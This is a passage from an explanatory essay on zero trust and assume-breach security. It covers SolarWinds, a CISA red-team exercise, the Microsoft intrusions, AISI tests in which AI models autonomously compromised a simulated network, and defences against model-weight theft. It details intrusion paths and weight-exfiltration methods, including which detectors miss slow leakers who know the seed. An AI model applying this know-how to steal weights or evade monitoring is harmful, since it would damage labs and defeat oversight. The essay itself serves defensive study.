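In August 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a general description of the design as Special Publication 800-207. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate decisions about each request, with least privilege, "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". An organisation that follows it should meet seven tenets, which in plainer words are:

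1. Treat every source of data and every computing service as a resource that needs protection.
2. Secure all communication, wherever on the network it starts.
3. Grant access to one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do the job.
4. Decide by a policy that takes account of current circumstances, such as the state of the device, the time and the user's normal behaviour.
5. Monitor the condition of every device, and trust none automatically.
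6. Check identity and permission before allowing access, and check again during the session where the policy requires it.
7. Collect as much information as possible about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the policy.

Rose and colleagues call these an ideal that few organisations will meet in full. They compare the old approach to an airport, where passengers go through one security check and then mix freely in the departure area, all trusted because of that check. Such an area in a network is an "implicit trust zone", and the aim is to make it as small as possible by moving the check closer to the thing it protects.

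The check has three parts. The policy engine decides whether to allow a request. The policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. The policy enforcement point sits between the user and the resource and lets traffic through only on the administrator's instructions. KuppingerCole's *A Look at NIST's Zero Trust Architecture* argues that separating the engine from the administrator adds nothing and may confuse people. Some products do combine them, but the separation is still useful for following a request, because deciding and opening the connection can go wrong in different ways.

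### One request, step by step

Suppose an employee in human resources wants to open the staff database from her work laptop. In one common arrangement, the enforcement point is split between a small program on her laptop, called an agent, and a gateway directly in front of the database. The database communicates only with the gateway.

The agent sends her request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine looks up her account and its privileges, the laptop's software and updates, the database's requirements, and any current warnings about attacks. If the engine approves the request, the administrator sends the agent and the gateway what they need to connect, such as a network address and a temporary encryption key. The agent and gateway then set up an encrypted channel, and she can start work. The administrator closes the channel when she finishes, or earlier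 if the session times out, she fails a repeat identity check or an alarm goes off.

These instructions travel on a "control plane" separate from the "data plane", which carries the records. An intruder on an ordinary laptop should therefore have no direct route to the policy engine.

The engine can require a request to meet every one of a set of fixed criteria, or it can give the request a score. For example, it might give 40 points for a hardware key, 30 for an up-to-date laptop and 30 for a request during the employee's usual hours, and the database might require 80. Her request scores 100 in the afternoon but only 70 at three in the morning, when the system might refuse it or give her read-only access.

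An engine can also consider a user's recent activity. Rose and colleagues give the example of an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 records a day. If the count suddenly passes 100, the system can send an alert. An engine that judged each request separately would approve them all, because each one falls within the employee's job.

These checks would have made the GRU's intrusion into the DCCC harder, though perhaps not impossible. The officers first logged in with a stolen password, and their computer would probably have failed the device check because it had no certificate. But X-Agent later ran on employees' machines. Requests from those machines would have come from the right device and account, so they could have passed the checks until monitoring software detected the infection or the officers did something unusual.

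### A stolen credential on 1,000 machines

Segmentation means dividing a network into parts and controlling the traffic between them. Suppose a company has 1,000 machines on a flat network, where any machine can connect to any other. An intruder who steals an employee's credential and takes over her computer can try to attack the other 999 machines from there.

Now suppose the company divides the network into 20 segments of 50 machines, with gateways that block any connection between segments unless a rule allows it. The intruder can directly try only the 49 other machines in the same segment. The number of pairs of machines that can connect falls by about 95%, from 499,500 to 24,500.

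An intruder who can connect to a machine may be able to exploit a flaw in its software, so segmentation limits which machines the intruder can connect to. Logging in normally requires an account with rights on the machine, and least privilege limits which accounts have those rights. The table shows what the intruder can reach directly if the gateways allow no traffic between segments.

| Network | Stolen account works on | Machines the intruder can connect to | Machines the intruder can log in to |
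|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Every machine | 999 | 999 |
| Flat | Three other machines | 999 | 3 |
| 20 segments | Every machine | 49 | 49 |
| 20 segments | Three other machines in the segment | 49 | 3 |

Real companies have to allow some crossings. If the gateways let administrators through, a thief with an administrator's account can get through too, and can again reach 999 machines. Shared services cause a similar problem. If all 20 segments use one file server, and the rules let that server open connections to any of them, an intruder who takes over the server has a route to the whole network. The VPN between the DCCC and the DNC was a permitted crossing of this kind.

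Segmenting a network also helps defenders detect intruders. A laptop in the accounts department rarely needs to connect to hundreds of machines in other departments, so a burst of refused connections from it is good evidence of an intruder.

The company could go further and put a gateway in front of each machine or small group, which NIST calls micro-segmentation. The difficulty is working out which routes between segments to permit. Twenty segments have 380 possible one-way routes between them (20 × 19), but 1,000 segments of one machine each have 999,000. If the gateways refuse traffic by default, the company has to write rules only for the routes that staff need. But it has to find out which those are and keep the list up to date, and Simmonds's undocumented firewall rules suggest that companies can fail to do this. For older systems that can't work with a gateway of their own, Rose and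 colleagues describe putting one gateway in front of a whole group, and they accept that it may not protect each machine in the group.

### SolarWinds and US policy

When NIST published its description, Russian intruders were already inside several US government networks. They had broken into SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software monitors other organisations' networks, and hidden malicious code in its updates. About 18,000 customers installed an affected update in 2020. The intruders chose a much smaller number of these customers to exploit further, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation that December, after finding that its own network had been breached. The US government later attributed it to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

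Perimeter defences had little chance of stopping this. The agencies' own administrators had installed the code, as part of a genuine update from a supplier they trusted, on servers that legitimately connected to much of the network.

In February 2021 the NSA published *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model*, which recommended the approach for national security systems, the Defense Department's critical networks and important systems at defence contractors. It told defenders to assume that any device or piece of infrastructure might be compromised, much as Plunkett had advised a decade earlier.

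President Biden adopted zero trust as policy for the civilian government on 12 May 2021 with Executive Order 14028. The order defines zero trust as a model that "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred" and therefore limits access to what people need and monitors for suspicious activity. As Spencer and Pizio note, the order gave federal agency heads 60 days to draw up a plan for adopting the architecture.

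In January 2022, the White House budget office turned this into specific targets in memorandum M-22-09, which agencies had to meet by the end of September 2024. Staff had to log in with multifactor authentication that resists phishing, such as a hardware key, because a fake page can trick people into typing in a code from a text message. Agencies had to encrypt web traffic inside their own networks. Each agency also had to make at least one internal system safe to use over the open internet without a VPN, as Google had done with its applications.

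The Defense Department published its own strategy in November 2022. It lists 91 activities that the department's organisations must complete to reach a "target level" by the end of September 2027, and another 61 for an advanced level.

As of December 2026, the civilian deadline is more than two years past and the military one is less than ten months away. A deadline is poor evidence of what an agency has built. An agency could issue hardware keys to all its staff and encrypt its web traffic while an old application still accepted almost any request from the office network. Rose and colleagues expected most organisations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defences indefinitely, and Google's experience makes that plausible. Google also had its own engineers to rewrite applications that didn't fit, while many agencies depend on suppliers for that work. NIST has since published a practical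 guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, by Borchert, Howell and colleagues, with contributors from suppliers such as Amazon Web Services and Appgate.

### What the design leaves exposed

A zero trust network gives a lot of power to the systems that decide who gets access, beginning with the one that confirms users' identities. Some victims of the SolarWinds intruders used a central server that issued a signed digital token to each person who logged in, and other services accepted the token as proof of identity. The intruders stole the signing key, which let them produce a valid token for any user without that user's password or hardware key. A policy engine that received a forged token would have started with a false identity and depended on its other checks to catch the error.

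The policy engine is also a target. Rose and colleagues warn that anyone who can change its rules can grant unapproved access, deliberately or by mistake. An intruder who takes over the policy administrator can open connections that the engine would have refused. Even reading the rules helps an intruder, because they show which accounts can reach the most valuable data. NIST advises limiting access to these systems more tightly than to any others, logging every change and auditing the logs.

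These systems also have to keep running. If the policy engine fails, or an attacker floods it with traffic, employees may be unable to open anything. The organisation can run copies in several places, but each copy is another system to protect. Managers may also want an emergency bypass, but an intruder could use it too.

Some administrators are now programs. In 2020 Rose and colleagues described authenticating automated security software as an open problem. A program might identify itself with only an API key, in effect a long password, whereas a human administrator would also need a second factor. They worried that an attacker might steal the key or trick the program into doing something the attacker had no permission to do.

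Suppliers remain a risk, as Orion showed. Zero trust can limit the damage from a malicious update. For instance, a rule that stopped the Orion server from contacting unfamiliar internet addresses could have cut the hidden code off from its operators. But the organisation also buys its policy engine, agents and gateways from suppliers, and a malicious update to those would compromise the controls themselves. Replacing a supplier after a security failure can be slow and expensive, because there is often no common format for moving the rules to another company's product.

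A zero-trust system may also grant requests from a dishonest HR employee, or from an intruder who controls both her account and her laptop, because the user, the machine and the records requested all appear legitimate. Limits on unusual behaviour help, but a patient thief can stay under them. If the alarm goes off at 100 records a day and the employee normally opens 25, a thief could take another 50 every day, or 12,500 over 250 working days.

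## What the record shows about planning for intrusion

If planning for intrusions works, the organisations that do it should catch intruders sooner and lose less to them. But victims seldom publish their losses, and nobody can count the thefts that didn't happen, so people usually measure progress by dwell time. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, which investigates breaches for its clients.

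### Mandiant's dwell-time figures

The median intruder in the cases Mandiant investigated in 2011 had been inside the network for 416 days, according to CIO's *Firms detect breaches sooner, but attackers have gotten nastier*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) put the median for 2025 at 14 days. eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015), SecurityWeek and Reed (2023) give the figures for most of the years between.

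| Year of the cases | Median days before detection | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | CIO |
| 2012 | 243 | eWeek |
| 2013 | 229 | eWeek |
| 2014 | 205 | eWeek |
| 2015 | 146 | CIO |
| 2018 | 78 | SecurityWeek |
| 2019 | 56 | SecurityWeek |
| 2020 | 24 | SecurityWeek |
| 2021 | 21 | SecurityWeek |
| 2022 | 16 | Reed |
| 2024 | 11 | Kutscher |
| 2025 | 14 | Kutscher |

The fall from more than a year to two weeks is consistent with companies having started to look for intruders already inside their networks. Victims also found the evidence themselves, rather than hearing about it from an outsider, in 52% of cases in 2025, up from 31% in 2014.

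But much of the fall in median detection time may come from a change in the attackers. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to announce themselves. SecurityWeek reported a median of four days for ransomware in the Americas and in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, at a time when successful ransomware attacks were rising quickly. Suppose investigators handle five spying cases one year, detected after 60, 90, 120, 150 and 200 days, for a median of 120. The next year they handle five identical cases plus six ransomware attacks detected after four days each. The median drops to four, although the spying cases took just as long to detect.

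The mix of cases can also push the figure up. Mandiant attributed the rise in 2025 largely to intruders who had stayed hidden for a long time, often on edge devices such as routers and VPN equipment, which typically lack the monitoring that ordinary computers have.

The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered yet, which are the worst failures of assume-breach planning. This makes detection look faster than it is. Breaches that a company handles alone are missing too. Charles Carmakal, a Mandiant vice president, told CIO that if a company detected a breach itself and shut it down within days, the breach would not be in the statistics. Companies that assume breach hope for this result, so the figures omit the doctrine's biggest successes.

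Investigators may not be able to tell when the intruder arrived, even in the cases that Mandiant counts. Kutscher describes BRICKSTORM, a back door that intruders plant on network equipment. It has stayed in place for nearly 400 days, but many organisations delete their logs after 90 days.

An organisation that mainly worries about a foreign intelligence service should pay more attention to the median stay in espionage cases, which was 122 days in 2025. In 2021, 8% of Mandiant's investigations found intruders who had been inside for more than a year and a half. The overall series is decent evidence that victims now learn about attacks sooner, but it only weakly supports the idea that they have become better at finding spies.

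### Five months inside a federal agency

Red-team exercises avoid some of these problems because the attackers know when they got in and what they reached. In early 2023 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US federal networks, began an exercise called SILENTSHIELD at a large civilian agency it has not named. Its red team imitated a foreign state's hackers for five months without warning the agency's defenders, then worked with the defenders for three months.

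CISA published an unusually detailed account. The team got in through a known flaw in a web server, which the target agency had left unpatched for three months. Old backup files on the server behind it contained the hash of an administrator's password, and the password was weak enough to crack quickly. The Solaris servers in this part of the network mostly had the same accounts, so one password opened many of them. But the team had no credentials for the agency's Windows network and could not get into it from there.

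They phished an employee instead. They then found a list of passwords that a former employee had left on an open file share. Two of the powerful accounts they took over had passwords more than eight years old. Through these accounts they reached a machine shared by several kinds of administrator, waited for someone with control of the whole Windows domain to log in, and stole that person's login token. This gave them control of the domain, and from there they moved into another federal organisation's network.

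The agency's security software quarantined several of the red team's tools, including the program in the first phishing email, but staff did not always check the alerts. A bug in another of the team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic in one afternoon, and the agency's tools did not flag it as unusual. Solaris administrators spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on their servers without telling the security team. The red team watched them and reinstalled its back door under a different name. CISA eventually had to tell the defenders about the intrusion.

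This happened about two years after President Biden's order on zero trust. CISA found that the agency's internal servers could connect to almost any other machine in the domain, and that its most sensitive servers had no noticeable extra protection. The exercise therefore shows that an official policy may change little in two years, but it isn't evidence of how a finished zero-trust network would perform.

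The agency's controls made the team's work harder wherever they had been applied, and the team succeeded by finding the gaps. Separate credentials kept the team out of the Windows network until the phishing email worked, though CISA thought a real attacker could probably have crossed from Solaris to Windows eventually by guessing weak passwords. Once the team was in, the agency's identity management system blocked "pass the hash" and a similar technique, so the team had to look for accounts that nobody had enrolled in the system.

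Afterwards the agency removed more than 30% of its Windows service accounts (accounts that programs use), rebuilt whole clusters of servers, and began monitoring its servers for unusual traffic to the internet. CISA reported that response times to known techniques improved measurably, but gave no figures. Defenders who meet the attackers every week are more alert than usual, so only a second surprise attack could show how much of the improvement lasted.

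CISA (2024) also described an exercise at an organisation that runs critical infrastructure, in which CISA's team took over a dashboard for industrial equipment and a domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts. CISA publishes these reports for their lessons, so they are not a random sample, and two successful attacks are weak evidence of how often such attacks succeed.

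### Microsoft as the hard case

Two foreign groups broke into Microsoft within a year of each other, even though it had full-time red and blue teams and, by its own account, had been assuming breach since 2009. The agency may have failed because it hadn't really adopted the doctrine, but that explanation is harder to apply to Microsoft.

In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, began reading email on Microsoft's servers. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

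The group forged login tokens with a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so it did not need anyone's password. The SolarWinds intruders had done much the same with their victims' keys. Microsoft's key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how the company's email service checked tokens let the group open the mailboxes of companies and governments as well.

An engineer who assumes breach would ask what happens if an attacker gets this key. The question leads to at least three precautions:

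- **Replace the key regularly**, so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand and infrequently, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage. It had planned to retire the 2016 key that March. No automatic alert warned staff how old the active keys were.
- **Limit what the key can open.** Microsoft had intended to, but it had not properly updated the software that was supposed to tell consumer keys from business ones.
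- **Watch for tokens that the company's own login system never issued.** Microsoft found out about the forged tokens only after a customer had reported something odd.

The customer was the State Department. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alert when a log showed unusual mailbox access. They could see this log only because the department paid for a premium licence. The rule had produced false alarms before, and the activity it flagged in June 2023 could have been normal, but they investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

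The department had, in effect, planned for a failure at a supplier it trusted. This is the episode's best evidence for assume breach, because a few people with one log caught an intrusion that Microsoft had missed. However, they caught it about a month after it began, and the emails had already been taken.

Microsoft cancelled the key in late June. Storm-0558 almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggests that it had lost its access. Microsoft then drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, and nine months later it still did not know. It knew that the same group had been in its corporate network in 2021. The group had compromised an engineer's device at a company that Microsoft then bought, and Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without noticing the compromise. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to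 the stolen key but has produced no specific evidence.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It noted that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked. It also criticised the company for leaving an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for six months.

Microsoft disclosed the second intrusion, by Midnight Blizzard, in January 2024, while the Board was still investigating the first. It began with a guessed password on an old test account. Microsoft's guide for developers warns about test environments. The Board did not investigate this intrusion, but noted that the intruders had reached source code and internal systems as well as sensitive corporate email.

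In both cases Microsoft had failed to apply its rule to something important. But supporters of any doctrine can explain away any failure by saying that people didn't follow it properly. Few companies have had more money, skilled staff or practice to help them follow this one. Microsoft stopped replacing its keys because doing so had caused an outage, and customers notice outages. Other companies will be tempted to stop for the same reason.

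The two intrusions count little against assume breach as a way of designing systems, but much more against the belief that a company with a red team has applied the idea where it matters. Red-team exercises may even be a poor way to find a problem like the old key, because a red team that must not interrupt the service or touch customers' data cannot try everything a spy would. A simple list of the company's most powerful keys, with their ages, would have shown that the 2016 key was overdue for retirement.

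Microsoft has since started a company-wide programme, the Secure Future Initiative. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote as a member of the Board that he had seen significant effort by the company to clear up old systems and improve basic security. His judgement was about effort and came only days after the Board's report.

### What AI has changed

Criminals were getting faster before AI played much of a part. Some gangs specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which does the damage. Kutscher reported that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

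By late 2026, AI models could carry out the difficult part of an intrusion themselves. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network until that April.

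AISI spent five months building the new network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The network represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes its defences, many of which follow the principles of assume breach. The corporate, management and research systems have separate sets of accounts. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the computers run security software. AISI did not plant a weakness for the models to find.

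Each model started on a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. The model had to obtain the password hash of the research systems' main administrator, without instructions on how to do so. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of runs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
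| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of the 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides trying known tricks, the models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it should have been. The network had no defenders to respond to alerts. A router configuration mistake let the models disguise their connections as internal ones, so they didn't have to break into the outer machines first. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. AISI had also disabled OpenAI's safeguards restricting hacking,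 so a member of the public could not simply have asked for the same attack.

Unlike real networks, however, Zero Energy had no employees to phish and no forgotten old systems. CISA's team had relied on both weaknesses at the federal agency.

AISI measured how long an attacker needs to reach the asset, but not how quickly defenders detect and contain the attack. Defenders would have to do both within about 15 hours to stop the median run. The staff at CISA's target had noticed too little after five months, though a good security team might have noticed the models' experiments within minutes. The models also had no defenders to hide from, and would probably have been slower if they had needed to avoid detection.

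The prices also undermine older ways of ranking attackers. RAND's scale for protecting model weights defines its weakest category of attacker, an amateur, as having several days and up to $1,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run fits comfortably within that budget. Amateurs could not yet repeat the result at will, because they would still need a first foothold and a model this capable without its safeguards. But a lab that uses such a scale can no longer assume that a skilled, patient attack requires a large team or budget.

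The AI-assisted attacks that organisations actually face are cruder. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a marked rise in them since September. Attackers were using tools meant for red teams, together with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. These tools search exhaustively and cost little to run, but they are noisy, and the NCSC had not seen them exploit any new kind of weakness. It said good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

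The evidence had changed quickly. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, as late as 3 November, experts had seen software makers fix a record number of flaws but had seen no corresponding rise in the exploitation of flaws.

The NCSC concludes that good practice stops nearly all attacks, yet two models had no trouble with a network that followed much of it. The most likely explanation is that most attackers don't yet have, or don't need, anything as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra. They can find a forgotten key in minutes, and if there isn't one, they can move on to another victim. The NCSC can also judge only the attacks it knows about, and noisy attacks are the easiest to notice. Its conclusion is reassuring for an ordinary company, but less so for an organisation that a capable attacker has specifically targeted.

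Defenders can use AI too, but they may benefit more slowly. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that defenders can't yet use it as freely as attackers can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if their program breaks something on a victim's network, but a company whose automated defence wrongly disconnects its own payment system causes the kind of outage that led Microsoft to stop replacing its keys.

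### The missing controlled comparison

None of this evidence comes from a randomised comparison of organisations that did and did not plan for intrusions. Companies decide for themselves whether to plan, and those with the most to steal tend to spend more on security. They also attract better attackers, so a simple comparison could make good defences look useless.

Better monitoring also distorts the count. If two companies each suffer ten intrusions a year, and one detects eight while the other detects two, the company with better monitoring would record four times as many breaches.

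Google and Microsoft provide the closest thing to a natural experiment. Google's analysts have linked Storm-0558, which breached Microsoft in 2023, to the group behind Operation Aurora, the 2009 attack that added urgency to Google's rebuilding of its own network. Microsoft lacked controls that other cloud providers had. This fits the view that redesigning a network in expectation of intruders improves security, but the comparison covers only two companies, and Google may have had intruders it never found.

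The case for individual controls is stronger, because some incidents show a control working. CISA's team stopped at a boundary it had no password for, and Storm-0558 changed its methods once Microsoft cancelled the key. Such cases are reasonable grounds for having separate credentials and replaceable keys, but nobody can work out from them whether a full programme of assuming breach cuts thefts by 20% or by 90%.

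AI attackers could make that question easier to study. Running 50 attacks on each of two versions of a simulated network would cost about $16,800 in model usage at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price. Researchers could add stricter internal barriers or a team of defenders to one version, keep everything else the same, and compare how often and how quickly the attacks succeed. They would learn much more about barriers than about the failures that hurt the federal agency most, such as unread alerts and administrators who didn't tell the security team what they had found.

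## Protecting weights from an attacker already inside the lab

To steal a model, an intruder who has undetected control of a researcher's account and laptop at a frontier lab still has to reach a copy of the weights, read it and get it out. A lab that assumes breach tries to block those steps even with the intruder already inside. At SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, RAND explicitly requires defenders to assume that attackers have "unexpected access or capabilities".

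### Fewer copies, and fewer people who can open them

Labs tend to make more copies of a model as they train it, study it and offer it to the public. An intruder needs only the worst-protected copy, and a lab can't restrict access to copies it has lost track of. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops. RAND recommends that labs gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as early as SL2, because many other controls depend on this step.

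The lab can then remove standing (permanent) access, as Microsoft did for its administrators. If 200 people have standing access to the weights, an intruder who steals any of their accounts can start copying at any hour. If each person instead gets access only for the two hours a month they need it, the average number of accounts that can open the weights at any moment falls from 200 to about 0.5 (200 × 2 hours ÷ 730 hours in a month).

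An intruder who has compromised a researcher's laptop can wait until her access opens, as CISA's red team waited for an administrator to log in. But the intruder then has two hours to use it instead of a month, and has to act while she is working and might notice.

If two people must approve access to the weights, neither an intruder with one stolen account nor a dishonest employee can open them alone. The control fails if the intruder takes over both accounts, perhaps through an administrator who can reset anyone's password. It also fails if the second person approves every request without checking it. Somebody who gets two requests a week is more likely to read them than somebody who gets 50 a day, so two-person approval works best when people rarely need to open the weights.

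RAND's experts disagreed about how far a lab should cut the number of people authorised to access its weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure without an aggressive cut, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

### Using a model without reading the file

RAND suggests that labs can avoid much of this trade-off by letting people work with a model without being able to copy it. Most researchers want to test a model or train it further, and few need to see the weights themselves. A lab can put a program between its staff and the file that holds the weights. When a researcher requests a test, the program reads the weights, runs the test and returns only the results. An intruder using her account can run tests too, but the program has no command for downloading the file.

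Attackers will then look for flaws in the program. At SL3, RAND recommends that any code with access to the weights offer only simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible. At SL4, the level meant to defend against ordinary operations by leading states, RAND also recommends specialised hardware for every external interface.

The intruder can still ask the model questions and, with enough answers, train another model to imitate it, which is called distillation. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on how many queries a single login can make. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need much more than its answers, so the lab has to build extra operations for them or grant exceptions, and each of those gives an intruder something else to try.

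### How fast two terabytes can leave

In 2016 GRU officers sent the DCCC's documents to a computer they had rented in Illinois. If a network blocks all outbound traffic by default, such a transfer fails unless that computer is on a list of permitted destinations. The same rule can also cut off hidden code, like the code in Orion, from its operators. A list of forbidden destinations is much weaker, because attackers can rent a new address whenever defenders block an old one.

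Some machines have to send data out, however, and for those the lab needs an egress limit:

time to copy = file size ÷ permitted rate

Copying two terabytes of weights out of a lab takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, but about 23 days at one megabyte a second. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could compress weights about 16-fold with little loss of performance, at least for a small model. That would cut the 23 days to about 35 hours.

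A slow transfer helps mainly by giving defenders longer to notice it. If they have a 5% chance of spotting the theft on any given day, they have about a 70% chance over 23 days but only about 7% over 35 hours. A lab that wants three weeks to detect a theft should therefore base its transfer cap on the size of the compressed file, which means roughly 60 kilobytes a second.

The cap also has to cover the whole facility. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a two-terabyte model, each share is 200 megabytes. If every server had its own allowance of one megabyte a second, the attacker could copy out the whole model in a little over three minutes.

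An intruder with administrator rights may be able to raise a cap on output that exists only in software. RAND's SL4 therefore includes output limits enforced by hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also calls for network equipment with a mathematical proof that no machine or program behind it can upload more than a set amount. Neither measure would stop someone from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out, so RAND also bans personal devices near the storage.

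RAND's experts had what it calls a "heated debate" about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and minimally disruptive, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both groups may be right about different machines. A server that stores weights for research may have little reason to send anything large outside, so a very low cap would barely affect the lab's work. The same cap could disrupt a public service, which has to send answers to its customers.

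If a service produces a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, the cap has to allow about four terabytes a day. (Tokens here are the fragments of text that a model writes, not the login tokens that intruders forge.) The table shows how long a thief would need to move the file at each rate.

| Permitted rate | Full file (2 terabytes) | Compressed 16-fold (125 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 100 seconds |
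| 4 terabytes a day | 12 hours | 45 minutes |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 35 hours |

A cap on volume therefore can't protect this service by itself. The figures in the middle row assume the thief could use the whole allowance and collect everything the service sent. Limits on each account would make that harder, but a well-organised thief could open many accounts.

### Checking that outgoing answers are real

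If a lab can't reduce the volume of outgoing traffic, it can check the contents. It might start by blocking traffic that doesn't look like ordinary text, such as long runs of digits. Rinberg and colleagues consider such filters a low-effort first defence that a capable attacker can easily get around, because an attacker who controls the server can hide data in answers that read normally.

A stricter proposed check relies on how a model generates text. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a program uses random numbers to choose one. If the lab fixes the seed, the starting value that produces those numbers, there should be only one correct answer to a given prompt. A second, trusted server can repeat the calculation and compare its tokens with those the first server sent to the customer. Hidden data would show up as tokens that don't match.

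The second server already has the whole answer, so it can check many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. Rinberg and colleagues say this typically handles three to ten times as many tokens, so checking every answer might add very roughly 10 to 33% to the computing needed to write the answers. Cryptographic proofs that the model had run correctly would require less trust, but producing them takes hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models the size of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023.

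Rinberg and colleagues, who include an Anthropic employee, tested their check on several openly available models. For one with 30 billion parameters, they calculated that an undetected attacker could use less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a one-terabyte model through a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one day.

The same percentage would allow up to 20 gigabytes a day through the trillion-token service. A thief would need at least 100 days to take the full two terabytes, but only about six to take a compressed copy. Both are much longer than 12 hours and 45 minutes, but six days is still short enough for a theft to succeed over a holiday. These estimates assume that the check works as well on a much larger model.

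In practice, honest servers sometimes produce different tokens, because tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens comes out ahead. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found at least one such mismatch in 41 to 87% of honest answers, depending on the model. Rinberg and colleagues had sorted individual tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous, but left open how to combine the evidence across tokens. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set an alarm to trigger at the first dangerous token, it went off in at least 98% of their simulated runs of honest traffic.

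Their own method keeps a running score that rises when an answer contains mismatches that are hard to explain by rounding and falls when it contains none. The alarm goes off only when the score reaches 200 times its starting value. They designed the method to have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, as long as traffic stays similar to what they used to set it up. In their tests, it raised no false alarms and caught every simulated attacker who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

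Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. On one of the four models, the method detected none of them within 250 answers. Labs therefore have good reason to keep the seed on as few machines as possible. The attackers who escaped detection leaked data very slowly, which would greatly delay the theft of an entire model but might not stop someone from taking a password or an encryption key.

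This protection fails if the intruder also controls the second server, because that server will then approve anything. Rinberg and colleagues recommend running the second server on separate hardware and software, so that one flaw is less likely to compromise both servers.

### Keeping weights encrypted while they are in use

A lab can easily encrypt weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a processor normally has to decrypt them before it can compute with them, and an intruder with administrator access to the machine can then read them from its memory.

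Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't look into, and decrypts the weights only there. The lab's key server releases the decryption key only after the chip proves cryptographically which program is running inside, a step called attestation. An intruder who swaps in a program that copies the weights should not get the key.

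RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed in 2024 that this was the right next step, though it was not yet ready for everyday use. Chip makers and cloud companies now sell the basic technology, and Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to use it for public services. They still describe the gap between demonstrations and working systems as substantial, for several reasons:

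- Different manufacturers' chips have no common format for attestation.
- Most of the effort has gone into running finished models, although training handles equally sensitive files.
- The protected area keeps out the lab's own security staff, who may need to look inside during an incident.
- Even advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

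Gekker and colleagues conclude that current technology was not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. For the longer term, they propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the weights and does all the calculations itself. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only a few fixed operations for running the model. They hope to keep the slowdown below about 10%.

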